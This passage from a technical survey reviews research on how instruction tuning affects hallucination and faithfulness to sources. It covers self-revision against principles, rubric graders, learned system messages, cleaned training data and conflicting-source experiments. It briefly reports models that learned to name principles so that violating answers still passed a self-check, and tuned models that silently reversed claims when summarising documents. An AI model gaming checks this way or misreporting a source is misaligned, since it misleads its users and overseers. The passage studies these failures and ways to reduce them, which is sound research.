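They also trained GPT-4.1-mini on such data and tested it without the principles in the prompt, which allows a comparison between a guideline in the prompt and one in the weights:

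| GPT-4.1-mini | Principles in the prompt? | Average conformance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | No | 1.68 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | No | 1.70 |
| Supervised tuning | No | 4.60 |
| No further training | Yes | 4.55 |
| Self-check and revision | Yes | 4.65 |

Supervised tuning on 1,664 revised answers did about as well as keeping the principles in every prompt. It also saves computation. The prompted answers took 742 tokens on average, and the full process of checking and revising took 3,717.

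Preference tuning had almost no effect, but its training settings were much weaker. It used 1,364 pairs, two passes over the data instead of three, and a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1 instead of 2. The low score may therefore be weak evidence about the method itself.

These scores measure conformance to the principles, not hallucination. The principles included using gentle humour, offering a poetic framing and considering consequences for seven generations. A grader can see at once whether an answer contains a joke, but must compare every claim in a summary with the source to check that nothing was added. Several of the principles also call for adding content, whereas a rule against unsupported details calls for removing it. A model given a different set of principles, one of which asked for references to American history, added the Great Depression when it revised its advice on children's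 chores.

Only one of the twelve principles directly concerns uncertainty, and it calls for explicit degrees of confidence. With the principles and the self-check in use, results on ordinary factual tests were mixed but close to the baseline. Accuracy rose from 94.7% to 95.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fell from 87.6% to 85.8% on a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. Neither test measures whether a model invents details in a summary.

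A model may also learn only to look compliant. Bell and colleagues found that the trained models could do worse than an ordinary one when they went through the self-check process again. They suggest that the models had learned to mention principles by name, so answers that violated those principles still passed the check. A summarisation model could likewise learn to open with "According to the notice" and still add the year.

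### A rubric for an automatic grader

A developer can instead turn the rule into a rubric, a set of marking instructions for a second model. For the library summary, the developer might instruct this model to check each claim against the notice and return a score. The developer can then keep only high-scoring answers as targets for instruction tuning, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

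Small choices in the rubric change what the model learns. The bad summary makes four claims: the closure on Monday, the roof repairs, the expected three weeks and the year of construction. Three are in the notice, so the summary scores 75% on a rubric that measures the share of supported claims and zero on an all-or-nothing rubric. "The library will close" would get full marks on both, so the rubric also has to reward coverage.

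Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, used GPT-4 to measure hallucination. GPT-4 received the source, the request and the answer, listed any passages in the answer that the source did not support, and gave a score from 0 to 10. Any score below 10 counted as a hallucination. They judged GPT-4 practical for evaluation but too expensive for training, where the grader would have to run at every step, so they looked for a task that a program could grade.

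### A system message learned from a synthetic task

In SynTra, the model receives a long list of random names and has to return, for example, the first five whose first name starts with E, in order. If the answer contains a name that is not on the list, the model has hallucinated. This applies the rule from the library example without requiring judgement, because each prompt has exactly one correct answer and a program can check it by comparing strings.

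The researchers generated 100,000 such examples and used two 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models, Orca and Vicuna, both derived from Meta's Llama. Before the new training, both models were fully correct on fewer than 1% of the lists and used only names from the list less than 17% of the time. The models also failed at two other candidate tasks, reversing the words of a sentence and interleaving two sentences, but those failures did not look like hallucination.

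Jones and colleagues then trained the system message, the general instruction that precedes a user's prompt, such as "You are a helpful AI assistant". They did not change its words. They appended a series of vectors in the numerical form in which the model processes text, and adjusted these vectors, $\phi$, while leaving the model's weights alone. The loss was

$$L(\phi) = \alpha\, L_{\text{names}}(\phi) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{ref}}(\phi)$$

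Here $L_{\text{names}}$ is the instruction-tuning loss on the correct lists. $L_{\text{ref}}$ measures how far the model's outputs on 50,000 ordinary reading questions have moved from its original ones, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. Without the reference term, the model could learn accidental features of the names task. For instance, correct lists never contain a line break, so the model might stop using line breaks and cut off answers that need them.

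For comparison, the researchers also trained all of the model's weights on the same data. They tested every version on 1,000 search questions with retrieved passages, 852 questions about meeting transcripts, and 207 conversations between doctors and patients from which the model had to write a clinical report. The table gives GPT-4's hallucination rates for the versions trained with the reference data:

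| Model | Search answers | Meeting summaries | Clinical reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, original | 12.2% | 18.1% | 47.0% | 25.8% |
| Orca, learned message | 10.5% | 15.8% | 28.6% | 18.3% |
| Orca, all weights trained | 19.6% | 28.0% | 47.0% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna, original | 26.2% | 31.4% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| Vicuna, learned message | 24.6% | 33.3% | 42.3% | 33.4% |
| Vicuna, all weights trained | 21.1% | 29.4% | 50.5% | 33.7% |

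The learned message helped Orca on all three tasks, but about four fifths of the total gain came from the clinical reports, the smallest of the test sets. Vicuna improved by only 2.5 points on average, and its hallucination rate on meeting summaries rose slightly, within the margin of error. The researchers had tuned the training settings on Orca alone, which may explain some of the difference.

Training all the weights gave better results on the names task but made Orca hallucinate more elsewhere. The reference data mattered even more for Vicuna. Without them, its average hallucination rate rose from 35.9% to 58.2% when all the weights were trained and to 48.3% with the learned message. Success on a simple, perfectly graded version of the rule therefore does not ensure that a model applies it to real documents.

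The researchers also checked whether the models hallucinated less only because they included less detail. They counted named items, such as drugs and conditions, in the clinical reports and looked for each one in the conversation. With the learned message, Orca produced 19.2% fewer items that were absent from the conversation and only 1.4% fewer that were present. Vicuna produced 32.3% fewer absent items but also 14.8% fewer present ones, so part of its improvement came from including less detail. The version of Vicuna with all its weights trained on names alone included only 0.2 items from the conversation per report, instead of 17.6, and GPT-4 still found hallucinations in 66.3% of its reports.

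The learned vectors work like a guideline, but nobody can read them, so a developer can't check whether they encode something like "use only the source" or a narrower behaviour that happens to help. The main experiments compare them with the original system message but not with a written instruction to keep to the source, which would have taken much less work.

### How much of the change comes from the guideline

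Besides the labelers' instructions, InstructGPT had new training data, a team of selected raters and two further stages of training that GPT-3 lacked. A team that wrote and ranked answers without any instructions on truthfulness might also have produced faithful summaries, since most people asked to summarise a notice would not add a construction date. The fall from 41% to 21% therefore measures the effect of the whole process.

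The link between guideline and behaviour is clearer in *Reflect*. Its principles call for things models rarely do unprompted, such as offering poetic framings or discussing seven generations, so GPT-4.1-mini scored only 1.68 before training. Its score rose to 4.60 after training on answers written under those principles, and the principles are almost certainly the reason. The same inference doesn't hold for factual consistency, because ordinary good answers already follow that rule most of the time, and an improvement could come from better examples of any kind. SynTra avoids the problem of varying human judgement, but it changes the training task rather than the wording of a rule.

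A model may also fail to learn the behaviour a guideline describes, even when the writers follow it. Lin, Gao and colleagues observe in *FLAME* that supervised tuning on more factual answers does not necessarily produce a more factual model. An experiment on guidelines therefore has to measure both the target answers and the trained model's outputs.

In such an experiment, researchers could randomly divide a team of writers into two groups and give both the same prompts and instructions, except that only one group's instructions would include a sentence on unsupported facts. The researchers would count the unsupported claims in each set of answers, train a separate copy of the same base model on each set, and then count the unsupported claims in the models' outputs. If the writers' answers differed but the models' did not, the effect of the rule would have been lost in training. If the two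 groups' answers were equally faithful, the sentence would not have changed how faithfully the writers answered. A third copy, trained on the answers written without the sentence but given the sentence in its prompt, would show whether training on the rule reduces unsupported claims more than stating it in the prompt.

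## Training a model to keep to the text it is given

A training pair for summarisation or document-based answering has a source, a request and a target answer. Developers who want the model to keep to the source can edit the answer until the source supports all of it. They can also edit the source, for instance by removing the fact the user asks for or replacing it with a false one. Ordinary instruction tuning already changes how closely a model follows a text without any of this editing, so methods that use the editing have to improve on the results of ordinary tuning.

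### What ordinary instruction tuning already does

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had ten language models summarise 100 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Three annotators judged whether each summary was faithful to its article. Six of the models came from OpenAI, three sizes of GPT-3 and three instruction-tuned models of roughly the same sizes. These are the average faithfulness scores, where 1 is perfect, for prompts that contained only the article and the request:

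| Parameters | GPT-3, CNN/Daily Mail | Tuned, CNN/Daily Mail | GPT-3, XSum | Tuned, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 175 billion | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The smallest tuned model did better than a base model 500 times its size, though by a narrow margin on XSum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning matters more than size. But they inferred the details of the tuned models from OpenAI's naming scheme, and their definition of instruction tuning includes reinforcement learning.

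Much of the gap arises because base models often don't do the task. The largest GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction and wrote irrelevant text. After summarising an article about a handbag, for example, it added a question about the article's main idea. With five example summaries in the prompt, the same model scored 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail, about the same as the tuned model's 0.98, so on that collection tuning seems mainly to have taught the model to produce a summary.

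On XSum, giving the models five example summaries lowered their faithfulness scores, from 0.97 to 0.77 for the largest instruction-tuned model and from 0.80 to 0.69 for the largest GPT-3. The examples were XSum's reference summaries, which come from the opening lines of BBC articles and scored only 0.37 for faithfulness. Two older systems fine-tuned on such summaries, Pegasus and BRIO, scored 0.57 and 0.58.

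Tuning may also help newer models less. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compared 19 models and found that all but Meta's Llama 3.2 series performed very similarly before and after instruction tuning. The untuned versions were often more factually consistent. Perhaps these base models could already follow a request to summarise, so tuning added little.

### Faithfulness and factuality before and after tuning

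Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, compared base models with their tuned versions on both kinds of hallucination. Their faithfulness score averages results on tasks such as summarisation, reading comprehension and following instructions. Their factuality score covers tasks without a source, including trivia questions and fact-checking. Higher scores are better on both. Vicuna is tuned from Llama 2 7B, and Zephyr and OpenHermes are tuned from Mistral 7B.

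| Tuned model | Faithfulness, base | Faithfulness, tuned | Factuality, base | Factuality, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 37.94 | 38.69 | 40.12 | 42.48 |
| Vicuna 7B | 37.94 | 37.13 | 40.12 | 51.42 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 39.75 | 42.32 | 44.49 | 44.60 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 38.62 | 43.26 | 55.41 | 50.74 |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.62 | 36.14 | 55.41 | 55.11 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 38.62 | 43.88 | 55.41 | 57.41 |
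| Falcon 7B Instruct | 32.81 | 33.61 | 41.74 | 38.90 |

The table shows that tuning can improve either faithfulness or factuality without improving the other. Across the seven tuned models, faithfulness rose in five and factuality in four, with median changes of +0.8 and +0.1. Hong and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that there is a trade-off in which tuned models keep closer to their input but do not become reliably more accurate about the world. Mistral 7B Instruct fits that description well, but Vicuna lost a little faithfulness and gained 11.3 points of factuality.

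The scores are also rough. The Llama 2 chat models and Zephyr went through preference training as well, so their changes are not due to instruction tuning alone. The faithfulness score also counts instruction following, which accounts for part of Mistral's gain. Hong and colleagues scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with reference summaries. Zhang and colleagues found that on XSum, ROUGE-L correlated negatively (−0.27) with human judgements of faithfulness, as might be expected when the reference summaries are so often unfaithful.

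### Removing unsupported statements from the answers

If a model learns to add facts from bad reference summaries, training it on better ones should make it do so less. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues tested this on records from a Boston hospital in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024). The source was a doctor's account of the patient's stay, and the target was the plain-language summary the patient received on leaving.

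Two sixth-year medical students marked everything in 100 of the doctors' summaries that the account did not support, except general medical advice. They found 286 such items. Most were probably not mistakes, since doctors know things about their patients that are not in that part of the record. But a model trained on these summaries has only the account to go on. The researchers removed or replaced every marked item, then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. Both copies summarised the same 20 new records, and the annotators did not know which model had written which summary.

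| Average per summary | Trained on originals | Trained on cleaned summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 2.60 | 1.55 |
| Missing key facts | 3.77 | 3.73 |
| Medical jargon terms | 1.05 | 1.68 |
| Length in words | 97.9 | 96.2 |

This is close to a fair test of the hypothesis, because the starting model and the sources were the same and only the target answers differed. The model produced 40% fewer hallucinations without writing less or leaving out more key facts.

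The sample is small, though, and the counts vary widely between summaries. If the two sets of summaries were independent, the drop of 1.05 would have a standard error of about 0.7. Using the same 20 records for both models should make the comparison more precise, but the averages alone do not show by how much.

Across the 20 summaries, unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7. Statements that contradicted the record rose from 3 to 4, and unsupported words, such as "mild" for a pneumonia whose severity the record did not give, fell from 11 to 10. Cleaner targets thus seem to have reduced the model's tendency to add whole facts more than its tendency to distort facts it was given. The counts are small, but the pattern is consistent with Maynez and colleagues' BBC study, in which systems distorted articles far more often than the journalists whose summaries they had learned from.

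Hegselmann and colleagues also put five summaries in GPT-4's prompt as examples. GPT-4 averaged 0.70 hallucinations per summary with the original examples, 0.40 with cleaned ones and 0.45 with no examples. For a model that already summarises well, cleaning mostly prevents the examples from causing more hallucinations.

Cleaning by hand is slow. Each annotator spent 30 hours on the 100 doctor-written summaries and another six settling disagreements, and the two had independently marked only about half of the final items. GPT-4 could not replace them. With its best prompt, it found about a fifth of the marked passages, and only a fifth of the passages it flagged were among them. Other researchers have dropped poor examples or revised tens of thousands automatically. Tanya Goyal and Greg Durrett kept the summaries but left the unsupported tokens out of the loss, so the model was not trained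 to predict them.

### Training against the unsupported words

Leaving a token out of the loss avoids training the model to produce it, but doesn't train the model to avoid it. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models to make such tokens less probable. Four small models summarised news articles and chat dialogues, and OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the spans that the source did not support. This produced about 112,000 training summaries, and those with no marked spans served as good examples.

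In the summary of the library notice, the marked span would be "built in 1962". Only the tokens in that span enter the loss for a bad summary. If the model gives one of them probability $p$, the researchers use one of two terms:

$$L_{\text{ascent}} = \epsilon \log p \qquad\qquad L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\epsilon \log(1-p)$$

The weight $\epsilon$ sets how much the bad summaries count, and the good ones get the usual loss with weight $1-\epsilon$. Both terms fall as $p$ falls. The first, called gradient ascent, has no lower limit, and its force on the token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so it is greatest when the model has already learned to avoid the token. The second, unlikelihood training, exerts a force proportional to $p$, which shrinks toward zero as the token becomes improbable. This probably explains why gradient ascent helped only at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and left the model unable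 to write coherent text at higher values, while unlikelihood training still helped at 0.7.

A third method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on good summaries and another on bad ones. It then adds a share of the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts a share of the second's.

The baseline was supervised tuning on the good summaries alone, so the comparison isolates the value of the bad ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues, GPT-4o rated consistency with the source on a five-point scale, giving 4.58 for the baseline, 4.64 for gradient ascent, 4.75 for unlikelihood training and 4.76 for task vector negation. In one dialogue, Robert asks Pam to text him a shop's address. The baseline's summary wrongly had Robert providing the address, but the summary from the model tuned with unlikelihood training got this right. The baseline's error is a distortion,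 which suggests that training on summaries marked as bad may correct some faults that training on good ones alone does not.

GPT-4o marked the training data and graded the results, so a model could improve its score by learning GPT-4o's particular criteria for errors. Scores from AlignScore, a separate detector, also improved, from 0.900 to 0.928 with task vector negation. Scores on a third metric, BARTScore, mostly got worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that BARTScore is unsuited to models trained to lower token probabilities. This is plausible, but no human readers checked the summaries.

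Bad examples can also come from the model itself. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) describes making a model write unfaithful answers by switching off the attention heads that carry information from the source. The researchers then tune the model on faithful and unfaithful answers, each following a marker that says which kind it is, and use the difference between the two modes to steer generation.

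### Sources that do not contain the answer

A model trained only on sources that contain the answer has no examples in which it should say that the answer is missing. In *Dial BeInfo for Faithfulness*, Razumovskaia, Vulić and colleagues (2023) added such examples to two sets of dialogues in which each reply depends on a source. In ordinary examples, the model received the correct source along with four randomly chosen ones, so it had to pick out the relevant text. Another 10% of dialogues came with five random sources and no correct one, and the target answer was "Could you please clarify or rephrase the query?"

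The choice of dialogues also matters. Razumovskaia and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which more than 60% of the replies in three standard dialogue datasets contained hallucinations. FaithDial, one of the two datasets they use, is a version of such a dataset with the replies corrected to fit the source.

Three sizes of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, were tuned further and tested on dialogues about cooking, travel and other subjects that the training had not covered. The tuning raised the share of words in the answers that also occurred in the source from 90–94% to 100% for all three sizes. This does not prove that the answers were right, since a model that copies an irrelevant sentence from the source also gets 100%.

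A test on 200 real conversations with a hotel booking system is more useful. GPT-4 rated each reply for faithfulness from 0 to 6:

| Model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL (3 billion parameters), original | 3.55 |
| Falcon 40B | 3.60 |
| Flan-T5 XL, BeInfo on general dialogues | 3.98 |
| Flan-T5 XL, BeInfo on hotel dialogues | 4.46 |
| GPT-4 | 4.63 |
| Flan-T5 XL, BeInfo on both | 4.81 |

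Two human raters ranked the three tuned versions in the same order, with scores of 3.64, 4.62 and 4.95, but did not rate the original model. GPT-4 also wrote the target answers for the 2,000 hotel examples used in training, so its high rating of the final model partly reflects that model's similarity to GPT-4's own answers.

A reply that asks for clarification or says the information is unavailable usually gets a rating of 4. The version tuned on hotel dialogues alone got mostly 4s and rarely gave wrong facts, so it was safe but often unhelpful. Replies from the version tuned only on general dialogues tended to be either perfect or wrong. Tuning on both gave the fewest wrong replies and still many perfect ones.

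All these comparisons are with untuned models, so they don't separate the effect of the added cases from the effect of ordinary training on dialogues. Random sources are also easy to recognise as irrelevant. It is much harder to notice that a page about the hotel's pool gives its location and rules but not its opening hours. Razumovskaia and colleagues say that sources closer in meaning to the question still need to be tested.

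### Why reliance on the source can fall during tuning

Training a model on sources that contain the right answer may not teach it to use them. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tracked how much models relied on a source that contradicted their stored knowledge during instruction tuning. Reliance rose at first, as expected, and then fell. They report that the fall began quite early in training, while results on standard benchmarks kept improving.

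One explanation for the fall in faithfulness to the source is that the model could have answered some training examples without it. If a passage says that Paris is the capital of France and the user asks for the capital, the model can copy "Paris" from the passage or recall it, and the loss is equally low either way. But if the user asks for the new director of a small company, and only the passage gives the name, the loss is high until the model learns to copy it.

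Early in tuning, examples like the one about the director have the largest gradients and push the model towards the source. As the model gets better at copying, those gradients shrink, and a larger share of the remaining training signal comes from examples like the one about Paris, where strengthening recall lowers the loss as effectively as copying does. Over thousands of examples, this can strengthen recall until the model answers from memory instead of the passage when the two disagree. Most benchmarks can't detect this change because they use accurate passages, on which recall and copying give the same answer.

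The mix of instructions can also weaken a model's use of the text it is given. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that models could lose some of their ability to extract information from a user's text after supervised tuning. Instructions that depend on such a text were rare in all three tuning sets they examined, so a model could learn to give the user's words less weight. Wang and colleagues added a special marker to the prompts of training examples that depended on a text. The tuned models performed better on tasks that require a source when the prompt included the marker.

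However, lower reliance on the given text is not always a fault. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of models from three families. When the prompt contained a short, unsupported false statement, the tuned versions rejected it much more often than the base versions did, and they more often gave neither the false answer nor the stored one. When a similar falsehood appeared in a coherent passage with evidence, both versions followed it 88% to 100% of the time. So at least part of the change is that tuned models reject unsupported claims more often, which many users would want.

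### Sources that contradict what the model has stored

Goyal and colleagues' explanation is a reason to train on passages that contradict reality, because a model that answers from memory will get those examples wrong. A developer can make such an example by replacing a key name or date in a passage with another of the same type and using the false answer as the target.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) presents one of the more elaborate versions, ProbeRAG. It splits a passage into single statements and discards those that have little to do with the question. A small classifier then reads the model's internal state to detect which of the remaining statements conflict with its stored knowledge. Fine-tuning uses a combined loss:

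$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}(1-\alpha_{ij})$$

Here $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the ordinary instruction-tuning loss. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how much token $i$ attends to an earlier token $j$ in a conflicting statement, and $P$ is the set of all such pairs. The second term therefore falls when the model attends more to statements that conflict with its memory.

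The researchers tested this on ConFiQA, a set of questions about passages with altered facts. The table gives the share of answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that exactly matched the altered passage:

| Method | Simple questions | Multi-step, one altered fact | Multi-step, several altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with the passage | 49.0% | 41.3% | 22.5% |
| Specialised prompt | 67.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% |
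| Preference tuning (Context-DPO) | 76.7% | 66.9% | 67.7% |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7% | 87.0% | 87.7% |

The effect is large, though filtering the passage probably accounts for some of it. A better prompt alone closes more than a third of the gap on simple questions and takes far fewer resources.

Every answer counted as correct in this table is false in the real world, so the table cannot show how much accuracy models lose on other questions when they rely more on sources. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports this loss for Qwen3 models of several sizes, on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. More source material in the fine-tuning examples made the models more accurate when a supporting source was available later. It generally made them less accurate when they had no source, or when the source conflicted with the correct answer. In a related finding, Lee, Yoon and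 colleagues report in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models trained with sources store less knowledge in their weights and use it less.

Training a model to keep to its source can also make it less useful in general. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), further tuning of Vicuna 7B on source-dependent tasks made it more faithful but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter answers explain part of the drop, but the scores still fell considerably when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. A company whose system always works from checked documents may accept these drawbacks. They are harder to justify in a general assistant, which often has to answer without a source or from a bad one.

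### Documents that contradict the model's beliefs

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied how models summarise documents that contradict what they would state from their stored knowledge. They wrote 940 pairs of documents on subjects ranging from health misinformation and social bias to arithmetic and political opinion. The documents in each pair share the same structure and style, and both present a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The claim agrees with the model's stored knowledge in the confirming version and contradicts it in the opposing version.

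A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The measure is then

$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}_{\text{confirming}} - \text{FaithRate}_{\text{opposing}}$$

where each FaithRate is the percentage of faithful summaries. If a model summarised 98% of the confirming documents faithfully and 90% of the opposing ones, its FaithGap would be 8 percentage points. A model that reported every document equally well would have a gap of zero. Because the documents in a pair are otherwise alike, a gap can't come from a general inability to summarise.

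All the aligned models that Zahraei and colleagues tested had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points, with the largest for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models tended to have larger gaps. For example, Llama 3.1's was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion.

For some open models, the developers had also released the checkpoints between training stages. After supervised tuning, the gap was between 4.2 and 12.3 points. It grew during preference tuning with DPO:

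| Model | After supervised tuning | After DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points | 2.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points | 4.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points | 7.4 |

The ratios understate the effect of supervised tuning, because DPO starts from the supervised model and the later figure includes the earlier gap. When Zahraei and colleagues ran both stages themselves on Llama 3.1 8B, supervised tuning produced a gap of 9.7 points, a little under half of the total, and DPO added 12.1. They also caution that the preference data may be responsible for the increase at the second stage, and that another algorithm trained on the same data might have the same effect.

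The type of failure changed as well. On safety-related subjects, Tülu 3 70B summarised 90.9% of the documents faithfully after supervised tuning and 36.3% after DPO. The share of summaries that stated the opposite of the document without indicating the change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

Here the model alters or suppresses a claim that is in the document rather than inventing one. The altered statement is still a faithfulness error, but it may well be true, like the corrected date in the Eiffel Tower example. A factuality test would mark the correction as right, and a faithfulness test that uses only accurate documents would never trigger the error. A model can therefore do well on both tests and still misreport what a patient told a doctor or what a witness claimed.

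Safety training explains some of the gap. When the researchers removed the safety data from both stages of their own training run, faithfulness on safety-related subjects improved by 2.2 points after supervised tuning and 7.5 points after DPO. Faithfulness on factual and mathematical subjects got slightly worse, so the gap on those subjects seems to come from stored knowledge overriding the source, much as Goyal and colleagues describe. The gap was close to zero on matters of opinion, where the models did not firmly favor any one view.

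The documents in this test are unusually forceful, and the most deceptive failures may be less common outside it. When seven models summarized 328 real posts containing health misinformation, their summaries were still unfaithful 37.2% to 45.7% of the time under a direct prompt, but they almost never reversed a claim silently. They mostly weakened it, for example by writing that the author "claims" something the post had stated as fact.

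Instructing models to be faithful helped most of them but made five of fifteen worse. Before the instruction, Google's Gemma 3 12B had often reported the claim and then added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful, but the instruction prohibited it from adding its own opinion. Changing the training data worked better. The researchers rebuilt the DPO pairs so that the preferred answer was the faithful summary of an opposing document, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

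## Why ordinary instruction tuning can increase invented facts

Instruction tuning can train a model to state facts it cannot recall, as in the example of the mountaineer's year of birth. In several experiments, this made models give more false answers to other questions, including ones they had answered correctly before. One explanation is that the model learns to answer whether or not it can recall the fact. Another is that training on new facts damages its recall of similar old ones.

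### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an April 2023 talk that imitating human answers is not enough to avoid hallucination. A model that imitates a person's answer learns to make the same kind of statement without the knowledge that person had.

Suppose a training question asks when a village theatre opened, and the correct answer is 1921. Before tuning, the model gives a probability of 20% each to 1912, 1921 and 1931, and 40% to "I don't know". The loss on the target is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training can reduce it in two ways:

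- The model can memorise the date of this theatre. The probability of 1921 then approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero.
- The model can stop abstaining. If it moves the 40% to the three dates in equal parts, each has a probability of one third, and the loss falls to ln 3, or about 1.10.

Memorising the date does not help with the next theatre, but dropping "I don't know" lowers the loss on every question whose target is a date. Suppose the model is given a new question about which it is equally uncertain, and one of its three candidate dates is right. It would have given a false date 40% of the time before tuning and does so 67% of the time after tuning, even though tuning added no information about the answer.

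If the model had already given 1921 a probability of 90%, the same target would only have strengthened a correct memory. So whether a true answer is a good target depends on which facts the model has stored, and the writer cannot see that. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman considered reinforcement learning an important part of the remedy but thought many problems remained unsolved.

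### Training on facts the model does not know

To test the argument, researchers need to know which facts a model has stored. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, worked this out for PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They took questions built from Wikidata entries, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and asked each one with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. The 170 answers placed each question in one of four categories:

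| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Correct for every prompt | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Correct for some prompts | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They measured each model when its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes over the data, and again after 50 passes, when it reproduced every training answer. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pre-training.

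The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the early point in training, it reproduced most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes, the unknown facts clearly reduced test accuracy, and the reduction grew with their share of the training set.

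A linear equation fits these results well, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy (in per cent):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and each $N$ is the number of known or unknown training facts that the model has learned to reproduce. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. The measured accuracy for such a set fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the early point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

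Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time. These are the percentages of correct answers on all test questions and on the highly known ones:

| Training facts | All questions, early | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known, early | Highly known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
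| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 training passes on unknown facts alone, the model got nearly half of the highly known questions wrong, even though the base model had answered them correctly under every prompt. Training on facts that the model recalled only under some prompts gave the highest accuracy, better than training on the best-known facts, probably because practice made its recall of the partly known facts more reliable.

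The harm also spread to kinds of question that were not in the training set. For instance, learning where places are could increase errors about who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for Schulman's argument, since a general habit of answering without knowledge would carry over to new kinds of question. But the coefficient for unknown facts was only −3.0 on these questions, compared with −8.3 on the familiar kinds. A general habit may therefore explain part of the harm, while the rest may depend on how similar the questions are to those used in training.

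In a further test, the researchers replaced the answers to the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". The model was then right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, both early and late in training, so longer training no longer reduced its accuracy. But at the early point it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% when trained on the original answers.

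These experiments used one model and questions with short answers. They also used 50 passes over the training data, compared with 16 for OpenAI's supervised version of GPT-3 and two or three for many instruction-tuned models. A developer who stops training early may see little of this damage, as long as one stopping point suits all the tasks in the data.

### Interference between similar facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models and looked for the cause. They used Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Their detailed results are for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts.

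Accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% within the first two passes, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%, so the unknown facts caused the fall, not tuning itself.

Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before tuning, so their figures measure forgetting. If tuning led a model to invent opening dates for theatres it had never known about, its score would not get worse, even though Schulman's argument applies most directly to that case.

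The researchers considered three explanations for the forgetting. The model may have copied the behaviour of always answering. It may have run out of capacity, so that new facts replaced old ones. Or the new facts may have interfered with old facts that the model represents in a similar way. To distinguish between these explanations, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

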